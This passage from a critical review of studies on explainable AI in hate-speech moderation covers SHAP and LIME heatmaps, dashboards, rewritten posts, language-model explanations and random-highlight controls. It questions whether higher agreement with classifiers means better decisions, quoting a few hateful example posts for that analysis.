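In the second cycle, 190 people recruited online rated the new version about 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 for usefulness, ease of use and their intention to use it. They had to have experience as moderators on social media, although some of their comments are about moderating groups, which is different from working through a platform's queue. One usefulness statement was that the interface "improves my performance in detecting hateful content". Nobody measured their performance and they had no other version to compare it with, so people who agreed were guessing.

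The third cycle did include a comparison. Meske and Bunde showed 180 people the screen with highlighted words and another 180 the screen without them. Everyone looked at several example cases and then filled in a questionnaire.

| Average rating (1 to 5) | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Mental effort | 3.56 | 2.51 |
| Informativeness | 3.25 | 3.89 |
| Own understanding of the process | 3.61 | 3.92 |
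| Trustworthiness | 3.39 | 3.94 |

All four differences were statistically significant, and the drop in effort was large. Weerts and colleagues found practically no difference in effort with SHAP plots, but their students rated each prediction separately, whereas these participants rated the interface as a whole. Participants who found the tool pleasant in general could have given lower answers to every question about effort. Meske and Bunde also don't mention assigning people to the two versions at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

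The rating for understanding is weak evidence that participants understood the classifier, because they rated themselves. Participants in the experiment by Kares and colleagues were also confident, but then made many wrong predictions.

Higher trust is only good if the classifier is accurate enough to justify it. This one was right on 86 percent of its 790 test texts, but it missed 79 of the 219 hateful ones. (The article's prose swaps false positives and false negatives, but its results table shows which is which.) Moderators who trusted it more when it labelled a text harmless would let more of those 79 through. Meske and Bunde acknowledge that they did not assess how the design affects task performance in a real workplace.

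### Forty volunteers and four kinds of label

In *Exploring Intensities of Hate Speech on Social Media*, Geleta, Eckelt and colleagues (2023) drew on Bunde's dashboard and used SHAP for the highlights. They also recorded what people decided about each post.

They first had 31 people sort roughly 1,450 English posts and as many German ones into four levels: no hate; intimidation; offence or discrimination; and promotion of violence. They used these labels to train a classifier for each language to separate hate from no hate. The English classifier was right on 72 percent of test posts and the German one on 68 percent. Another classifier predicted which of the three hateful levels a post belonged to. It was right 38 percent of the time in English and 48 percent in German, compared with 33 percent for random guessing.

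The dashboard shows a moderator the post and the predicted label, with each word coloured by its SHAP value. A gauge of the classifier's confidence and a bar chart of the most influential words appear next to this. The dashboard also gives the predicted level of hate and lists similar posts with the same level. The moderator then accepts or rejects the prediction and, if the post is hateful, chooses a level and a penalty for its author. Moderators can also give each explanatory feature a thumbs up or thumbs down, but Geleta and colleagues don't report these votes.

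Forty volunteers, 34 of them university students, stood in for moderators. They read posts with a suggested label and gave their own rating, choosing another level if they disagreed. The four groups differed in where the suggested label came from, and one group used the dashboard. The table gives the share of suggested labels that each group accepted.

| Suggested label | English | German |
|---|---|---|
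| From a person | 60% | 58.6% |
| From the AI | 64% | 58.6% |
| From the AI, revised by a person | 76% | 56% |
| From the AI, shown in the dashboard | 68% | 76% |

Agreement was highest with the dashboard in German and with human-revised labels in English. The most informative comparison is between the two groups that got their labels from the AI, one with the dashboard and one without. The dashboard group accepted 17.4 percentage points more of the labels in German and 4 points more in English. Comparisons with the other two groups are harder to interpret because their labels may have been better or worse than the AI's.

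The results for human-revised labels are a reason to be cautious about these differences. Agreement was highest for revised labels in English and lowest for them in German, with a 20-point gap between the two. It's hard to see why human correction would help so much in one language and not at all in the other. The posts, the revisers or the volunteers may have differed between the languages, and any of these could also have affected the dashboard's results.

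Volunteers rejected about 40 percent of the labels that came from people, even though seeing somebody else's answer usually draws people towards it. Geleta and colleagues also used labels from people to train and test their classifiers. They had only slightly more labels than posts, so most posts probably had a single annotator. An accuracy of 68 percent therefore means that the classifier matched one person's judgement 68 percent of the time, and another person might well have disagreed.

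### Why agreement is not accuracy

Suppose we set that problem aside and treat the annotators' labels as correct. Suppose also that the German classifier was right on 68 percent of the posts in the study, as it was on its test posts, and that the only labels are "hate" and "no hate". Out of 100 posts, the classifier is right on 68 and wrong on 32. Volunteers with the dashboard accept 76 of its labels and reject 24. With only two labels, anyone who rejects a wrong label chooses the right one.

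In the best case, all 24 rejections are of wrong labels. The volunteers then accept all 68 right labels and 8 wrong ones, so 92 of their decisions are correct (68 acceptances and 24 rejections).

In the worst case, all 24 labels the volunteers reject are right. They then accept the other 44 right labels and all 32 wrong ones, so they judge only 44 posts correctly. Agreement of 76 percent is therefore compatible with any accuracy from 44 to 92 percent.

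The same reasoning works for other figures. Let $a$ be the classifier's accuracy, $g$ the share of labels people accept, and $x$ the share of posts on which the classifier is right and people accept its label. People accept a wrong label on $g-x$ of the posts, so they reject a wrong label on $(1-a)-(g-x)$. Their own accuracy $p$ is the share of right labels they accept plus the share of wrong labels they reject:

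$$p=x+(1-a)-(g-x)=1-a-g+2x.$$

A study that reports only $a$ and $g$ leaves $x$ unknown. It can't be larger than $a$ or $g$, and it can't be smaller than $a+g-1$ or zero. Putting these limits into the formula gives

$$|a+g-1|\;\le\;p\;\le\;1-|a-g|.$$

The German group that saw the AI's labels without the dashboard agreed with them 58.6 percent of the time, so its accuracy could have been anywhere from 26.6 to 90.6 percent. The dashboard could have raised accuracy from 26.6 to 92 percent, or lowered it from 90.6 to 44. Both are very unlikely, since one group would have to be perversely bad at the task. But the agreement rates don't show how accurate each group was within these ranges, or even which group was more accurate.

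The German dashboard group accepted 17.4 more labels per 100 posts. By the formula, the effect on accuracy could be anywhere from a 17.4-point fall, if all the extra labels they accepted were wrong, to a 17.4-point rise, if all were right. The dashboard improved decisions only if more than half of those extra labels were right, and Geleta and colleagues don't report how many were.

A perfect moderator would accept every right label and reject every wrong one, and so would agree with this classifier on 68 percent of the posts. The dashboard group agreed on 76 percent, so it must have accepted at least 8 of the 32 wrong labels per 100 posts. The group without the dashboard was 9.4 points below 68 percent, so it must have rejected at least 9.4 right labels per 100 posts. Both groups made mistakes, and we can't tell which made more without a direct measure of overreliance, so the dashboard group's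 higher agreement isn't necessarily a good sign.

These calculations assume two labels, but volunteers who disagreed with a suggestion had to choose among the levels of hate. Geleta and colleagues don't say whether agreement meant accepting "hate" or the exact level. If it meant the exact level, the AI's suggestions were probably wrong more than 32 percent of the time, because it predicted the level correctly for less than half of the hateful test posts. High agreement would then be more worrying. Rejecting a wrong label would also no longer guarantee a right answer, because a volunteer could replace "intimidation" with "promotion of violence" when the annotator had chosen "offence".

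Geleta and colleagues may have had the data to calculate accuracy. If every group judged the same posts, the human labels they showed to one group could have served as an answer key for the others. Volunteers often rejected those labels, so the answer key would have been poor. Having several people label each post, and separating the posts they agreed on from the disputed ones, would have improved it.

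### A heatmap among other features

Even if the dashboard did improve decisions, the heatmap might not be the reason. One group saw only plain AI labels, while the dashboard group saw the heatmap, word chart, confidence gauge and similar posts together, so this comparison can't separate the heatmap's effect from that of the other features.

The similar posts could easily have mattered more than the heatmap. They give a moderator something to compare the post with, and the fraud analysts who tested SHAP asked for this kind of context. But this dashboard selected similar posts with the same predicted level. If it wrongly classified "My landlord called immigrants parasites, so I moved out" as offensive, it would select similar posts also labelled offensive. These would probably be real insults to immigrants, not harmless posts that quote such an insult. A moderator would then see only posts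 that appeared to support the flag. This could raise agreement a good deal while making wrong flags harder to catch.

The confidence gauge has a more basic problem. Geleta and colleagues calculated it from the entropy of the predicted probabilities and say that higher values indicate greater certainty. Entropy measures the opposite. If $p_k$ is the probability the classifier gives to label $k$, the entropy is

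$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k.$$

With two labels, a classifier that gives each a probability of 0.50 has an entropy of 1, the maximum. With probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10, the entropy is 0.47, and with probabilities of 1 and 0, it is 0. As described, the gauge would therefore show the most confidence when the classifier rated both labels equally likely. The article may simply have described the gauge incorrectly, since the programmers could have reversed the scale before displaying it. If they didn't, the gauge encouraged volunteers to trust the least reliable predictions most.

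The bar chart of influential words probably added little, since it mostly repeats what the colours show. Meske and Bunde had removed a similar chart from their own screen for that reason. But seeing the same words marked as important twice could make a moderator think the classifier's reasons are better supported than they are.

Geleta and colleagues also didn't tell volunteers which group they were in, so that the volunteers would judge objectively. This could work for the three groups that saw only a label, because a label from a person looks the same as one from an AI, but not for volunteers who saw a confidence gauge and SHAP values. Some of them may have accepted more labels because the dashboard looked like serious technology, whatever it displayed.

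It is also unclear how many people were in each group. Geleta and colleagues write that they randomly assigned 10 participants to each group for each language. Four groups and two languages would require 80 people, but the study had only 40, whom they divided between English and German by language skill. Perhaps each group had 10 people in total, or about five per language. In a group of five who all judged the same number of posts, one person who accepted every label instead of half of them would raise the group's agreement by 10 percentage points.

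The paper also reports no significance test for the differences in agreement, and readers can't calculate one because it doesn't give the number of posts per person. The 4-point difference in English could easily be chance. The 17.4-point difference in German is harder to attribute to chance, but with so few people it could still come from two or three volunteers who accepted nearly everything.

### The conclusion and the useful findings

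Geleta and colleagues conclude from the higher agreement in the German results that explainable AI "improves the decision-making capabilities of moderators". By the same reasoning, the English results would show that human-revised labels improve decisions more than the dashboard does. They also suggest that the explanations made people more confident in their choices, but they report no measure of confidence. The data better support the conclusion that a small group of German-speaking volunteers accepted more of a mediocre classifier's labels when the labels came with the dashboard, and that the increase was slight in an English-speaking group. Whether this improved their decisions depends on which labels they accepted.

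Their abstract is more cautious and calls explainable AI a promising way to make machine learning more trustworthy, which is reasonable for a prototype. This study and the one by Meske and Bunde are both design science research, in which researchers build a tool for a practical problem, test it and improve it based on what they learn. Such a study can show that a tool is feasible and that people can operate it, and it can identify which parts annoy them. A platform would need to know all of this before running an expensive trial.

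The volunteers also chose penalties, a choice that had nothing to do with SHAP. In English, people who assigned a higher level of hate tended to choose a harsher penalty, with a correlation of 0.54 (0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one). Lower levels usually went with deleting the post or a temporary ban, and higher ones with a permanent ban. In German the correlation was only 0.19. These results, mostly the English ones, give some support for showing moderators a level of hate instead of a plain yes or no, but a classifier that gets the level wrong more often than right isn't ready to suggest one. Participants also proposed adding categories for irony and sarcasm.

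Meske and Bunde's interviews could help researchers design a fair test of heatmaps. If moderators find the colours too intrusive to look at all day, a trial might show no benefit simply because they had learned to ignore them. Meske and Bunde came close to running a good test. They had the same screen with and without highlighted words, and 360 people with moderating experience. If they had also asked each person to decide on every example, and had included enough examples that the classifier got wrong, they could have measured whether the highlights led to better decisions.

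## Highlighted words compared with other explanations of flagged posts

In *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested two kinds of explanation, a heatmap and a version of the post rewritten just enough to avoid the flag. The heatmap was shown on its own, whereas Geleta and colleagues tested one as part of a dashboard. People shown heatmaps felt less distressed than people shown no explanation, but they took longer, and there's no sign that they made better decisions.

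### Twelve flagged tweets

Nguyen and colleagues trained RoBERTa to detect anti-Asian hate in tweets about COVID-19. From their test set, they took the 13 flagged tweets the classifier was least confident about, and later dropped one. Six of the remaining 12 flags were wrong, so participants had plenty of mistakes to catch.

The 283 participants lived in the United States and came from Prolific, a website for paid studies. About half were Asian. All knew that an AI system had flagged every tweet. They were randomly assigned to see no explanation (93 people), heatmaps (97) or rewritten tweets (93), with group sizes inferred from the published statistics.

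The heatmaps came from LIME, which Risch and colleagues also used. LIME deletes words from a text, fits a weighted sum to the classifier's outputs for the shortened versions, and uses each word's weight as its score. A SHAP heatmap looks much the same to a reader because it also colours each word by one number, the word's share in one output. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's weighted sum produces SHAP values if the shortened versions count in the right proportions during fitting. LIME and SHAP can still colour the same tweet differently, but their heatmaps should affect readers in similar ways.

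The rewritten tweets are called counterfactual explanations. One replaced "chinese virus" with "corona virus", and participants learned that this change would remove the flag. A heatmap doesn't show whether a given change would be enough. Nguyen and colleagues wrote these versions by hand because a program designed to write them often produced nonsense and ChatGPT strayed too far from the original. Their results therefore show how fairly good rewritten tweets affect readers, but not how the ones a platform could have generated automatically in 2023 would affect them.

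They measured five outcomes:

- Accuracy was the share of the 12 tweets that people judged in line with the dataset's labels.
- Labelling time was the total time people spent on the 12 tweets.
- Mental discomfort was the change in six negative feelings, such as sadness, fear and anger, which people rated from 1 to 5 before and after the task. The total could change by up to 24 points in either direction.
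- Stereotype activation was the average increase, on a scale from 1 to 5, in agreement with three statements critical of China or other Asian countries.
- Perceived workload was the sum of six ratings from 1 to 7, on matters such as effort, time pressure and frustration.

| Outcome | Heatmap compared with no explanation | Significant results for rewritten tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | no significant difference reported | lower than with heatmaps |
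| Labelling time | longer | longer than with no explanation |
| Mental discomfort | lower | none overall |
| Stereotype activation | no significant difference reported | higher than with no explanation |
| Perceived workload | no significant difference reported | none overall |

(The paper gives no significance test for the differences in labelling time.)

Discomfort rose by 3.42 points among people who saw no explanation and by 1.70 among those who saw heatmaps (p = 0.033). The effect size, on the same scale as Hedges' g, was −0.31, with a 95 percent interval from −0.59 to −0.04. The effect is small, less than a third of a point on each of the six feelings. It could still matter to someone who reads hateful posts all day, if it lasted. But the study measured people's mood once, right after 12 tweets, and a moderator might get used to the colours within a week.

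The result also needs to be replicated. Three groups and five outcomes allow 15 comparisons, even before splitting people by ethnicity, and Nguyen and colleagues don't mention correcting for multiple comparisons. The p-values they report for significant findings are all between 0.01 and 0.05, so some of these findings may well be due to chance.

### Why accuracy was below one half

Average accuracy was 47.6 percent with heatmaps and 46.5 percent with rewritten tweets. Someone who accepted every flag would have scored 50 percent.

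The scoring may explain part of this. Participants could call a tweet anti-Asian hate, hateful in some other way, or not hateful, and either kind of hate counted as a "hate" answer. But the dataset's labels covered only anti-Asian hate, so a tweet that abused somebody else would be labeled "not hate", and a participant who correctly called it hateful in some other way would get no credit. Nguyen and colleagues had added the "hateful in some other way" option because some people in a pilot had called tweets harmless only for not mentioning Asians or COVID.

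The labels may be doubtful too. Two undergraduates labelled the dataset, and its creators kept only the tweets on which both agreed, but the classifier's least confident flags are still likely to include borderline cases. People's scores varied less than if everyone had tossed coins (a standard deviation of about 10 points instead of 14), so they weren't simply guessing. They may have accepted most of the flags, or agreed with each other and disagreed with the undergraduates, but the averages don't show which. Nguyen and colleagues published their data, so another researcher could check by separating the correct flags from the mistaken ones, which would also show whether heatmaps increased overreliance.

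The paper's figures for the comparison between heatmaps and rewritten tweets are also inconsistent. The printed averages differ by 1.1 percentage points, which, with the printed spreads, gives an effect size of about 0.10 and a p-value of about 0.5. The paper states an effect size of 0.34 and a p-value of 0.022, so at least one of the printed figures must be wrong. If the stated effect size and the spreads are right, the difference was about 3.6 points, or less than half a tweet out of 12.

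The comparison with no explanation matters more to a platform, which can leave heatmaps out. Nguyen and colleagues report only statistically significant results in their main text, and they report none for accuracy in this comparison. With groups of this size, they would probably have detected a gain of four or five points, but could easily have missed a gain of two. People with explanations took longer, a result that appears in the appendix, where a caption calls it "obvious and not necessarily interesting". The extra time matters to anyone who pays moderators by the hour, and Nguyen and colleagues had suggested in their introduction that explanations might make the work faster.

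### Feeling better by reading less

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that heatmaps reduced discomfort because people could look at the few most "hateful" words without considering the rest of the sentence. If so, heatmaps can also lead to mistakes. A moderator who looks only at "immigrants" and "parasites" in the post about the landlord will probably remove it. Ignoring context is harmless only with plain insults, which platforms mostly want to leave to software anyway.

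Nobody tested this guess, for example by tracking where people looked. The longer labelling times count somewhat against it, although reading the heatmap as well as the tweet also took time. Working out what the colours mean may instead give people some distance from an insult. That would be much better for a platform, because moderators could feel better and still read the whole post.

In *HateBuffer*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to protect moderators more directly by changing what they read. Eighty people moderated 100 comments for a fictional news site. One group saw the comments as written. For the others, the researchers covered the name of the targeted group, replaced offensive expressions with milder ones, or did both and let people click to see the original.

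Changing the text didn't measurably improve people's emotions or reduce their fatigue, although in interviews participants described the tool as a buffer that gave them time to prepare for the hateful wording. With 80 people in four groups, the study could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Nguyen and colleagues found for heatmaps, so it is weak evidence either way on whether milder exposure helps. Accuracy was similar in all four groups, between 75 and 80 percent. But people who saw the altered comments rated the hate as less severe, so moderators who set penalties by severity could make them too light.

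### Rewritten tweets and the people they insult

Agreement with the stereotypes rose by an average of 0.19 points among people who saw rewritten tweets and 0.10 among people with no explanation (p = 0.023). Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the rise was larger with rewritten tweets because some of them were still hateful. One tweet called the Chinese losers who always retreat, and removing its "#ChineseVirus" hashtag was enough to avoid the flag. Participants then saw the same insult again, with a message that the classifier had rated it acceptable.

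Explaining a decision with a rewritten post carries a real danger, regardless of the numbers. The rewritten post accurately shows the classifier's boundary between hateful and harmless, but if that boundary is wrong, the display can present a hateful sentence as harmless.

The numbers are weak evidence about prejudice. Two of the three statements were about the Chinese Communist Party: that it spies on innocent people with cameras, and that it and President Xi should apologise to the world. People can agree with both without being prejudiced against Asian people. The formula also counts any fall in agreement as zero, so random variation in someone's answers will sometimes show up as an increase but never as a decrease.

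Among people who saw rewritten tweets, discomfort rose by 4.11 points for Asian participants and 1.74 for others (p = 0.045). Asian participants also felt worse with rewritten tweets than with heatmaps (p = 0.035). The gap between Asian and other participants wasn't significant with heatmaps or with no explanation, but this doesn't establish that rewriting widened the gap, because a gap of similar size can be significant in one group and just miss significance in another. Still, it could plausibly hurt people to see a second version of an insult to their own group and be told it is now harmless.

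Asian participants were also faster with rewritten tweets, averaging 257 seconds for all 12, compared with 349 seconds for non-Asian participants. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a platform could save money by giving posts about a minority to moderators from that minority, who would then bear more of the distress. They suggest fines or other rules to discourage this. Heatmaps look safer on this evidence but may still have side effects. Stereotype activation with heatmaps was 0.17 among non-Asian participants and 0.08 among Asian participants, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.083).

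### Explanations written in sentences

Unlike a heatmap, a sentence can state that an author is quoting someone or spell out an insult that the author only implies. In *BiasX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) asked 454 crowd workers to moderate 30 posts: ten that were easy, ten that were subtly toxic, and ten that looked toxic but were harmless. A classifier had got the 20 hard posts wrong.

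Some workers saw explanations that the researchers wrote. These named the targeted group and the implied stereotype, or gave the reason a post was harmless. Other workers saw explanations in the same format from GPT-3.5, a language model. A third set of workers saw only the name of the targeted group, and a fourth saw no explanation.

| Posts | GPT-3.5's explanations that were correct | Workers correct with GPT-3.5 | Workers correct with the researchers' explanations |
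|---|---|---|---|
| Subtly toxic | 60% | 56.4% | 64.1% |
| Toxic-looking but harmless | 90% | 77.7% | 80.1% |
| Easy | 100% | 98.0% | 97.0% |

Compared with no explanation, the researchers' explanations raised accuracy by 7.2 points on subtly toxic posts and 7.7 points on harmless posts that looked toxic. These gains are larger than any in the heatmap and SHAP experiments with moderation tasks, but the test favored the explanations. The researchers had chosen posts whose correct labels they agreed on, then written explanations that largely revealed those labels. Workers still misjudged over a third of the subtly toxic posts, so they weren't simply copying the explanations.

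Zhang and colleagues report a gain of 2.4 points on subtly toxic posts with GPT-3.5. That is hard to square with their other figures, which put workers with GPT-3.5 7.7 points below those with the researchers' explanations, and so half a point below those with none. They may have scored the two comparisons differently. Either way, the gain was small at best, and both kinds of explanation raised the median time per post from 10.6 seconds to about 15. Seeing only the targeted group's name took nearly as long and didn't improve accuracy. (Highlights that label each part of a rule give moderators more than a name, so this result says little about them.)

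Wrong explanations made workers less accurate. In one case, GPT-3.5 described a subtly toxic post as harmless. Only 39.8 percent of the workers who saw this explanation judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4 percent of those who saw no explanation.

Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) studied this danger on a larger scale in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*. They took 100 tweets from HateXplain and had GPT-3, an older language model, argue both that each was hateful and that it was not. 2,400 people recruited online took part, and three people rated each tweet with each kind of explanation, from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful).

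| Explanation shown | Average rating of non-hateful tweets | Average rating of hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Short argument that the tweet is hateful | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Short argument that it is not | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Both short arguments | 3.14 | 3.97 |

One tweet told people to ban the Nazis before worrying about what its author posts. When prompted to explain why the tweet was hateful, GPT-3 generated the explanation that it played down the severity of Nazi ideology. This explanation is fluent but wrong, because the tweet opposes Nazis. A moderator in a hurry might accept it. If the word "nazis" were highlighted in red instead, the moderator would at least have to work out what the author meant.

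Wang and colleagues conclude that explanations can cause people to misclassify roughly 20 percent of tweets, which overstates what they measured. They counted a tweet as misclassified if most of its three raters gave a different answer from most of three other people who had seen no explanation. HateXplain's own annotators had disagreed on half the tweets, and if opinion on a tweet is evenly split, two panels of three will reach different majorities half the time even when neither sees an explanation. The shifts in the average ratings are better evidence, and they show that a wrong argument can move people by about 0.4 or 0.5 points on a five-point scale. The study doesn't measure how often a model would argue for the wrong side, because the researchers told GPT-3 which side to take.

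Wang and colleagues recommend showing both arguments because doing so left the average ratings almost unchanged. But unchanged ratings aren't necessarily right. Also, when the researchers showed two long step-by-step arguments, together averaging 173 words, 69 of 300 people didn't scroll far enough to read everything.

In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested arguments on both sides in a task with clear correct answers. The 450 participants were ordinary users in Germany, not moderators, and their task was to report illegal posts under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act. Each participant saw ten harmless posts and two illegal ones, such as one calling foreigners parasites who should be driven out, and had to choose the German law that an illegal post broke.

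One group got a single suggested law with a short rationale. Another got arguments for and against several laws, without one being selected in advance. A third worked without AI. For everyone with AI help, the system was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other. It might, for example, wrongly favour the law against inciting crimes for a post that incited hatred.

| | One suggestion with a rationale | Arguments for and against |
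|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 s | 236 s |

The 28-point gap when the AI was wrong is large and statistically clear. It is less clear how much of the gap comes from the arguments, because the single suggestion was already highlighted on the screen and people could leave it there. Sekwenz and colleagues didn't include a group that saw a suggestion without a rationale, so the experiment can't show whether the rationale made people more likely to accept mistakes. Their accuracy comparisons also leave out the people who worked without AI.

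Seeing arguments on both sides did not improve people's own written reasons. Reasons written with a single suggestion and its rationale were rated slightly higher than unaided ones, but the difference was not reliable. These ratings don't support the abstract's claim that such a suggestion can make people's reasons worse than unaided ones.

The better design depends on how often the AI is right. If we treat the small difference on correct suggestions as real, a single suggestion leads to more correct answers than arguments on both sides only when the AI is right more than about 86 percent of the time. With a system that is right 68 percent of the time, as Geleta and colleagues' German classifier was, the same figures imply that people would answer correctly 79 percent of the time with arguments on both sides and 74 percent with a single suggestion.

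## Meaningful highlights compared with random ones

Highlighting can draw attention and suggest that there was a reason for the model's output, whichever words are highlighted. If people do better with highlights than with plain text, the improvement may therefore have nothing to do with the choice of words. Researchers can test this by showing some participants the same amount of highlighting on randomly chosen words. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2019) included such a group in an experiment on fake hotel reviews.

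### Random colours on hotel reviews

Crowd workers read 20 reviews of Chicago hotels and decided whether each was genuine or deceptive. Without help, they were right 51.1 percent of the time, about the same as chance. The classifier, a linear model that gives each word a fixed weight and adds the weights up, was right 87 percent of the time.

Each version of the screen had 80 participants. One version showed only the classifier's prediction. Another added a heatmap that coloured the ten words with the largest weights, using darker blue for larger weights. A third coloured ten words at random.

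| Display | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | All predictions accepted | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 65.1% | 60.0% | 64.4% | 61.9% |
| Prediction and random heatmap | 74.5% | 65.9% | 73.4% | 69.3% |
| Prediction and real heatmap | 79.4% | 74.1% | 78.7% | 72.5% |

The real heatmap raised acceptance by 14.3 points, and the random one raised it by 9, nearly two thirds as much. Without the random group, Lai and Tan could easily have credited the whole increase to the classifier's reasons, which the random heatmap did not show.

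Accuracy rose too, because this classifier was far more accurate than the participants, so almost anything that made them accept its predictions would have made them right more often. *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* (Carton, Mei and Resnick, 2020) makes this objection to studies in which the model outperforms the people. Moderators can't count on a model being more accurate than they are, especially on the ambiguous posts that platforms leave to them.

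Lai and Tan found that people accepted more predictions with the real heatmap than with the random one (p < 0.001). They infer that the weights gave people useful information, beyond "the placebo effect", but their own breakdown makes this doubtful. The real heatmap raised acceptance of correct predictions by 4.9 points compared with random colours, and of wrong ones by 8.2. If the weights had helped people judge the predictions, acceptance should have risen mainly for the correct ones. A more likely explanation is that words with large weights look like better reasons, whether or not the prediction is right. The 8.2 could be partly chance, since the figures for wrong predictions come from only about 210 answers per display, but there's no sign that people got better at spotting mistakes.

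This heatmap was also about as faithful as a heatmap can be, since it showed the weights that make up the linear classifier, although the colours didn't show which prediction each word supported. Overreliance still rose, with participants accepting 74 percent of wrong predictions, up from 60 percent.

### Why a study also needs plain text

Psychologists call an explanation with no real content placebic, after the placebo in a drug trial. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) report that very few studies of explainable AI include one. In their experiment, 189 people practised choosing the best age to claim US Social Security. After each practice case, some read a real explanation of the best answer, some read an empty one, and some read none. In a later test without help, people who had read real explanations made smaller errors than those who had read empty ones, but the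 two groups were equally satisfied.

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested written accounts of SHAP values on language models, using a placebo control. Adding text raised the models' confidence whatever its content, and the accounts didn't improve accuracy. Because the readers were language models, this is at best a hint about how people would react.

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, reports that about half of the studies comparing explanations with either no explanation or a random one found a gain in trust. It would be better to count the two kinds of comparison separately, because only a comparison with random highlights separates the effect of choosing the right words from the other effects of adding colour to plain text.

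Random highlights can also do harm, which would make real ones look better than they are in a study that doesn't include plain text for comparison. Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, had 1,337 crowd workers classify scientific abstracts and product reviews. Other workers had highlighted the passages they considered relevant, and the researchers varied how many documents had useful highlights. Accuracy was not significantly better than with plain text even when all the highlights were useful, and on product reviews it was significantly worse when only a third of the documents had useful highlights.

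In a follow-up with six long abstracts per page, highlights that were mostly useful cut the median decision time from 23 seconds to 13, with no loss of accuracy.

### One hundred crowd workers and seven displays

Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues (2025), in *Hate Explained*, compared meaningful highlights with both random ones and plain text, on a task much closer to moderation. They recruited 100 native English speakers through Clickworker, a website for paid online tasks, and each judged about 63 posts as hate speech or not. (The ethics statement calls the participants professional moderators, which is hard to reconcile with the recruitment.)

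Intent highlights marked passages that expressed one of five kinds of hostility: derogation, threats, incitement to hate crimes, negative comparisons, or general animosity. Group highlights marked mentions of social groups, from neutral names to slurs. Each type of highlight had its own random control. Two other displays showed a probability of hate speech, one from a classifier and one from a random number generator, and the last display showed plain text.

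| Display | Participants' accuracy | Time per post | Usefulness of highlights (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent highlights | 79% | 33.3 s | 3.81 |
| Random control for intent | 66% | 38.3 s | 2.69 |
| Group highlights | 68% | 34.1 s | 3.46 |
| Random control for groups | 64% | 39.5 s | 2.54 |
| Classifier's confidence | 71% | 31.8 s | – |
| Random confidence | 67% | 33.7 s | – |
| Plain text | 67% | 27.0 s | – |

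Accuracy was 13 percentage points higher with intent highlights than with random highlights, and 12 points higher than with plain text. Random highlights and plain text gave about the same accuracy, so most of the gain came from the content of the intent highlights, not from colour itself helping or random highlights doing harm.

Carvallo and colleagues report significance tests only for all the displays together, not for particular pairs. If the roughly 6,300 decisions were evenly split, each display had about 900. A 13-point gap would then be very unlikely to arise by chance, even though decisions by the same person aren't independent. The four-point gaps for group highlights and confidence values could well be chance. The classifier was also right on 64 percent of the posts in the group highlights setting, compared with 70 percent in all the others. Either the posts or the classifier must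 have been different, and harder posts would have hidden some of the benefit of group highlights.

Participants rated the random highlights about one point less useful than the real ones, so the random highlights didn't fool them the way they seem to have fooled people in the hotel study. Perhaps this is because anyone can see that a word like "the", highlighted in red, has nothing to do with hate. The highlight displays also seem to have shown no prediction or score, so random colours couldn't have led people to accept a machine's answer, and the experiment can't show how highlights would affect a moderator's reliance on a flag.

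People took about six seconds longer per post with intent highlights than with plain text. At these rates, a thousand posts would take 9.3 hours instead of 7.5, with about 120 more correct decisions. Many platforms would probably accept that tradeoff. It may be better still for professionals, since *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024) found that they were 7.4 percent faster with structured explanations. Random highlights slowed people down most, by 11 to 12 seconds, possibly because people were looking for a reason behind the colours.

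### Real and random confidence values

Participants who saw confidence values also rated confidence from 1 to 5, averaging 3.08 with the classifier's real values and 3.12 with random ones (p = 0.99). Carvallo and colleagues conclude that people couldn't reliably tell meaningful values from meaningless ones.

This is plausible. A reader can compare a highlight with the post, but can't tell from the post whether 0.90 is a sensible score. People could learn that a score is worthless from how often it was wrong, but the study doesn't seem to have given them that feedback. The ratings are weak evidence on this point, though, because the article describes them as ratings of how certain the model appeared. Random scores can look as certain as real ones, so similar averages don't prove that people would have trusted both equally.

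Lai and Tan found a similar effect when they told participants how accurate the classifier was. People accepted more of its predictions when told it was about 50 percent accurate, no better than chance, than when given no accuracy figure. Adding that this meant "correct 5 out of 10 times" lowered acceptance by about 10 points and removed the effect. The two studies suggest that people may respond more to the presence of a number than to its value. A platform that puts a score beside every flag shouldn't assume that moderators will weigh it properly. Stating how many flags with a similar score turned out to be correct might help, but neither study tested that.

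### Marking relevant text and explaining a model

It would be easy to read the 13-point gain as support for SHAP or LRP, since their output can look much the same on the screen. But Carvallo and colleagues didn't use highlights to explain a classifier's decision. They had GPT-4o, a large language model, mark intents and groups in training posts, and trained a separate program, a tagger, to mark them in new posts. If a platform replaced its hate-speech classifier with a completely different one, the tagger would still highlight the same words. SHAP values and LRP scores would change, because they describe the classifier. (The classifier in this study had learned from posts with intent tags inserted, so the tags could affect its scores, but the highlights don't show whether they did in any given case.)

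A highlight that marks relevant text is good if it points to what matters under the rule, while a feature attribution is good if it identifies what the classifier used, even if that was irrelevant to the rule. Both might well mark the same words in "Immigrants are parasites". In "My landlord called immigrants parasites, so I moved out", a good intent tagger would mark nothing, because the author isn't attacking anyone, but a faithful SHAP plot for the invented classifier A would still give "immigrants" and "parasites" long bars. Dhara and Sheth describe this pattern in real false positives, where SHAP sometimes picked out single trigger words that weren't toxic in context.

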